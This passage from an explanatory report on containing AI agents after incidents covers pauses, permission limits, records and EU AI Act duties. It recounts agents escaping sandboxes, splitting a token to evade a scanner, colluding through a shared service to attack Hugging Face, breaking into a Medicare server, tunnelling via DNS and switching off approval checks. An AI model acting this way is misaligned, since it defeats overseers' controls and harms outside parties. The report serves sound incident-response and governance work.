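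An incident-free period after a fix is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the company's agent cleans up tables 20 times a week and, without a fix, would damage something once in 200 runs. There is a 67% chance that four weeks would pass without damage even if the fix did nothing. Lowering the upper limit on the damage rate to 0.1% by waiting would take 3,000 clean-ups without damage, or nearly three years. People are also more careful just after an incident and may avoid the task that caused it, and some damage goes unnoticed.

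### What to record

To judge the fix, an outsider needs more than the company's statement that it has restricted access. The most useful evidence is a record of the failed direct attempt, including the exact command, the type of credential, the time and the database's unedited reply. The company should also publish the account's permissions before and after the change, along with a list of the other credentials the agent could reach and what each one allows. The list is just as useful with the secret values removed.

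The company should state which versions of the model and the agent's software it used in the test runs, who chose the tasks and how, and which tools it made fail. It should give the total number of runs, including any that crashed or that it excluded. Reporting attempted, blocked and completed harmful actions separately would let an outsider tell whether the agent avoided harmful actions or the restriction blocked them. Reporting how many ordinary tasks the agent completed before and after the change would show how much the restriction interferes with useful work. *SNARE* is a good model for record-keeping because it saves each run's commands and output, along with the files as they were before and after the run, so another researcher can score the run again under different rules.

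Cross recommends giving every change to an agent a named owner, a record of the tests and a documented outcome. The record should also state what would make the test results out of date. A new model, an added tool or a token with wider access can give the agent a way around restrictions that held during testing, so the owner should rerun the tests after any of these changes.

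## When to withdraw more than a permission

Thorough tests take days, but an operator has to decide within hours what the agent may still do. The smallest response is to remove one permission. The operator can also pause all of the agent's actions by removing its tools and revoking its credentials, but still let it answer questions. The most drastic response is to take the model offline. OpenAI used all three responses on internal models during 2026, and its experience helps show when removing one permission is not enough.

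### When one permission is too little

Narrowing works best when the operator knows how the damage happened. The company whose agent deleted a second table, for example, may find the command and the account that ran it in its database log. It can then remove that account's right to delete and keep the agent working. If it knows only that the table is gone, it has to guess which permission to remove. Pausing the agent is then safer, and the pause only has to last until someone finds out how the agent deleted the table.

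The operator should also withdraw more than the permission if a repeat of the incident couldn't be undone, as with a leaked password or an email to a customer. An undo period makes a second deletion tolerable, but only if the agent can't also reach the backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which a single failure could reach both the live data and the data for recovering it.

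Harm to outsiders is another reason for caution, because they never accepted the risk, can't read the agent's logs, and may not notice anything wrong. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models got out of the test environment. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. An operator therefore can't count on complaints to reveal that a restriction has failed.

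The case for a pause is also strong when the restriction works only if the model follows it, or when other copies of the agent are still running, two problems that OpenAI encountered.

### A model that worked around its limits

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff used it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack. The task came from a public contest whose instructions asked entrants to submit their results on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could submit there. Earlier models had given up at that point.

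OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The result was harmless and even useful to them. If the model had posted a customer list instead, others would also have seen it before OpenAI closed the submission.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that was grading it. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner could not detect the whole token. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

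Checking actions one at a time works poorly against this behaviour because each step can look acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use of the whole model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that watches the entire session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

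That judgment was generous in at least one case. The model had tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and did no damage only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access anyway and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. thezvi, a commentator on AI, praised the pause and the disclosure but called working around restrictions to finish a task "the most classic alignment failure of all". If that is right, the monitor makes the model safer to use but doesn't remove its tendency to work around restrictions.

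An agent that has already defeated one restriction will probably test the next, so adding a second scanner of the same kind would have been a poor response. Using a credential that lacks the relevant rights is much better, because the agent can't gain those rights by splitting the credential into pieces. If the operator can't set such a limit quickly, pausing the agent is better.

### Agents that stay in contact

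OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on the same day the company discovered a swarm of its agents attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents went on to join the attack. The agents communicated by writing files that others could read to Artifactory, a service that OpenAI's researchers used to fetch software components. They also used Artifactory to get onto the internet.

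Revoking one agent's credential would have done little here, because the other agents could have carried on, and any of them might have had a copy of what the first had found. OpenAI needed to shut off the shared service. Until it understood the service's role, the only reliable response would have been to halt every agent that could reach the service.

Artifactory became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If that date and Kahn's are both right, OpenAI knew something was wrong two weeks before it knew about the attack. An operator in that position has a good reason to pause first and investigate afterwards.

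Even a working halt may not reach every copy of an agent. Jarmak discusses a worker program that keeps writing to a shared system because it never received notice that it had lost its assignment. The remedy is to number each assignment and have the shared system reject any write that carries an old number. An operator who can't do this should find and stop any running sessions, scheduled jobs and helper agents before assuming that revoking a permission was enough.

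OpenAI's response combined restrictions of every size. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could safely resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

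Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the breach and closed it to researchers. The decision was easy in one respect, because OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype and no customer lost anything.

### The Medicare portal

While OpenAI was repairing its research systems, an Australian government agency still didn't know that another OpenAI agent had broken into one of the agency's servers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

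On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It obtained both public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records, taken credentials or deleted anything.

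OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am local time on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

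The agency was slow to pass on the news, but OpenAI caused most of the delay. The email came 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. During that time, the company paused some of its training, resumed it, and announced stricter controls.

Narrowing the agent's permissions could have contained only part of this failure. Removing its open web access would have stopped it from reaching the portal again, but also from doing its research on live websites. The weakness was on Services Australia's server, where anyone else who found it could have used it, and only the agency could repair it. When an agent has broken into someone else's system, telling the owner is as much a part of containment as revoking access, and the operator shouldn't wait until it has finished searching its logs to do so.

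### The second pause

OpenAI's August controls included a stronger separation between research systems and the internet. On 20 September, an agent found a way through.

The agent was training on search tasks, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. It tried to reach a search engine directly and was blocked. But it could still use the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. OpenAI hadn't filtered DNS requests tightly enough, and the agent used them to send questions to a public chatbot.

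TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this was a top-priority alert, staff missed that limit by a wide margin.

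OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-enabled use of its most capable models. The company explained that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. That assumption had proved false, so every other run that relied on it had lost part of its justification.

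If the failed restriction applied to only one agent, stopping that agent is enough. If other agents depend on the same network filter, token type or approval screen, the operator should stop them too until someone has repaired it. For example, a company that finds that one agent's "read-only" database account allows writes should check every other agent with that type of account before letting them continue.

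The pause lasted until 1 October. By then OpenAI had blocked the DNS route in two independent layers, so that a mistake in one wouldn't reopen it. OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. According to 北京商报, the company had already penalised escapes of this kind in the old run, which suggests the penalties alone were too weak.

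Kahn concluded that the August measures had been insufficient. That seems right about the network restrictions, but the new monitoring revealed the escape within minutes, whereas the Medicare breach had gone unrecorded for weeks. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to need further pauses.

### Offline training and a 35-second stop

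OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the arrangements that followed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI surrounds each job with a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

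OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, these models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI found these routes itself, which is reassuring, but they are also a reason to expect that others exist.

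OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, using a central system called Control Room. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. The delay occurs because the system relies on a stored copy of each job's permission to run, which it refreshes at intervals. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room fails, research jobs that use the most advanced models stop producing output. This is the right default, because otherwise an agent or an ordinary fault could disable Control Room and leave the job running.

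With this system in place on 20 September, the person who acknowledged the alert could have ended the run about 19 minutes after the agent's first query to the chatbot. Noticing the problem would have taken almost all of that time. A fast stop is therefore a poor defence against quick, irreversible harm. PocketOS's agent deleted a volume in nine seconds, so a stop that takes 35 seconds would have been too late even if someone had been watching. A command that the agent has already started on another machine may also keep running after the model's output is stopped.

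These measures apply to models in research. Once OpenAI lets its staff use a new model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and at that stage it relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring of every use. Staff who use OpenAI's coding agent must normally also run a reviewer that checks risky actions.

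### What happened to ChatGPT

The public products stayed available throughout. Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on customer-facing products was continuing while some training was on hold. 北京商报 reported that the September pause affected neither ChatGPT nor the service other companies use to access OpenAI's models.

There were reasons to treat models in development differently from released ones. OpenAI points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack had also left out the filters that keep released models from pursuing dangerous hacking, because it was meant to measure the models' full ability. ChatGPT's users did not depend on the control that failed in September, the network filter around a training environment.

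Still, the habit of looking for ways around obstacles may persist in a released model. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it reviews alerts from its staff's use of a model before releasing that model. Its pauses are good evidence about when to stop an agent, but they are little evidence about keeping a chat open after an incident, because the public was talking to different models from the ones OpenAI had paused.

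### The cost of taking away too much

A company loses time and money when it pauses an agent or restricts it too much. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At a smaller company the losses would be different, such as a week of manual clean-up or customers waiting for answers.

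Taking away an agent's ability to look things up can also make its work less safe, because the agent then reasons from partial information, as Replit's agent seems to have done when it told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered. An operator who removes both read and write access may prevent harmful actions but make harmful advice more likely.

Users also tend to restore permissions that an operator has removed. Some of Replit's users wanted their development and live databases joined again, and one Cursor user turned off deletion protection to get through a clean-up. An agent may also bypass its own restrictions. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's earlier sessions under the new safeguards, the model opened a second coding session with the approval checks switched off to reach a command-line tool, although it could have reached the tool with them on. A restriction that blocks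 ordinary work many times a day gives both users and agents a reason to look for a way to turn it off.

Operators can reduce this pressure by restoring access in stages. In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first, so the work most useful for fixing the problem didn't have to wait for the rest. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence about another. For the company with the deleted table, a month of correct edits would be a reason to let the agent edit more rows, but little evidence that it can be trusted to delete them.

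The person who ordered the pause should also write down what will end it, because otherwise a pause tends to end when people get tired of it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to document their safety argument before continuing any such training run. For an ordinary operator, a page could be enough if it names the route the agent took, the change that closed it, and the test the change passed.

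### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get credit. A general coding agent usually wouldn't count as high-risk, so these duties probably wouldn't have covered a deletion like PocketOS's, even in Europe.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank applicants and email those it rejects. One applicant hides an instruction in their CV, and the agent ranks that CV first and rejects several better candidates. The employer considers switching off the agent's email tool but letting it continue to rank applicants.

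Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Removing the email tool doesn't give them a way to stop the ranking. Cutting off the model isn't enough by itself to ensure a safe state either, since an agent that stops halfway through a batch may have rejected some applicants and left others waiting.

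Article 20 requires a provider, usually the company that sells the system, to act immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. It must make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Removing one function could be enough if that fixes the fault. In this example, removing the email tool wouldn't be enough, because planted text could still distort the ranking. It might have been enough if the agent's only fault had been sending emails to the wrong people.

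The employer's duties are stricter. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think its use of the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The article has no provision for suspending only part of a system. An employer might argue that disabling the faulty function removes the danger, but keeping the rest running on that basis would be legally risky.

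A provider that narrows an agent's permissions must still report serious incidents under Article 73. These include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, and less time for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later finding about the cause. A provider that changes an agent's permissions in the first hour should therefore save the old settings, the logs and the model version first.

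Under the 2024 text of the Act, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the amended timetable before relying on any of these dates.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also requires large developers to report certain critical incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both laws. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones that might get around oversight. California's definition of a critical incident mostly concerns deaths,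 injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach might not have met it. But OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after recording that breach, nearly twice as long as a 15-day limit would have allowed.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The claim concerns OpenAI's safeguards before the attack, so the offline training and the 35-second stop don't address it, however well they work.

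The broadest current guidance outside the law comes from the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents gives ten principles for managing their risks, starting with least privilege. It lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, so an operator who has narrowed an agent's permissions still needs a way to stop it and a person able to judge when to do so. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The September escape fits that description, since filtering DNS requests is a long-established security measure.
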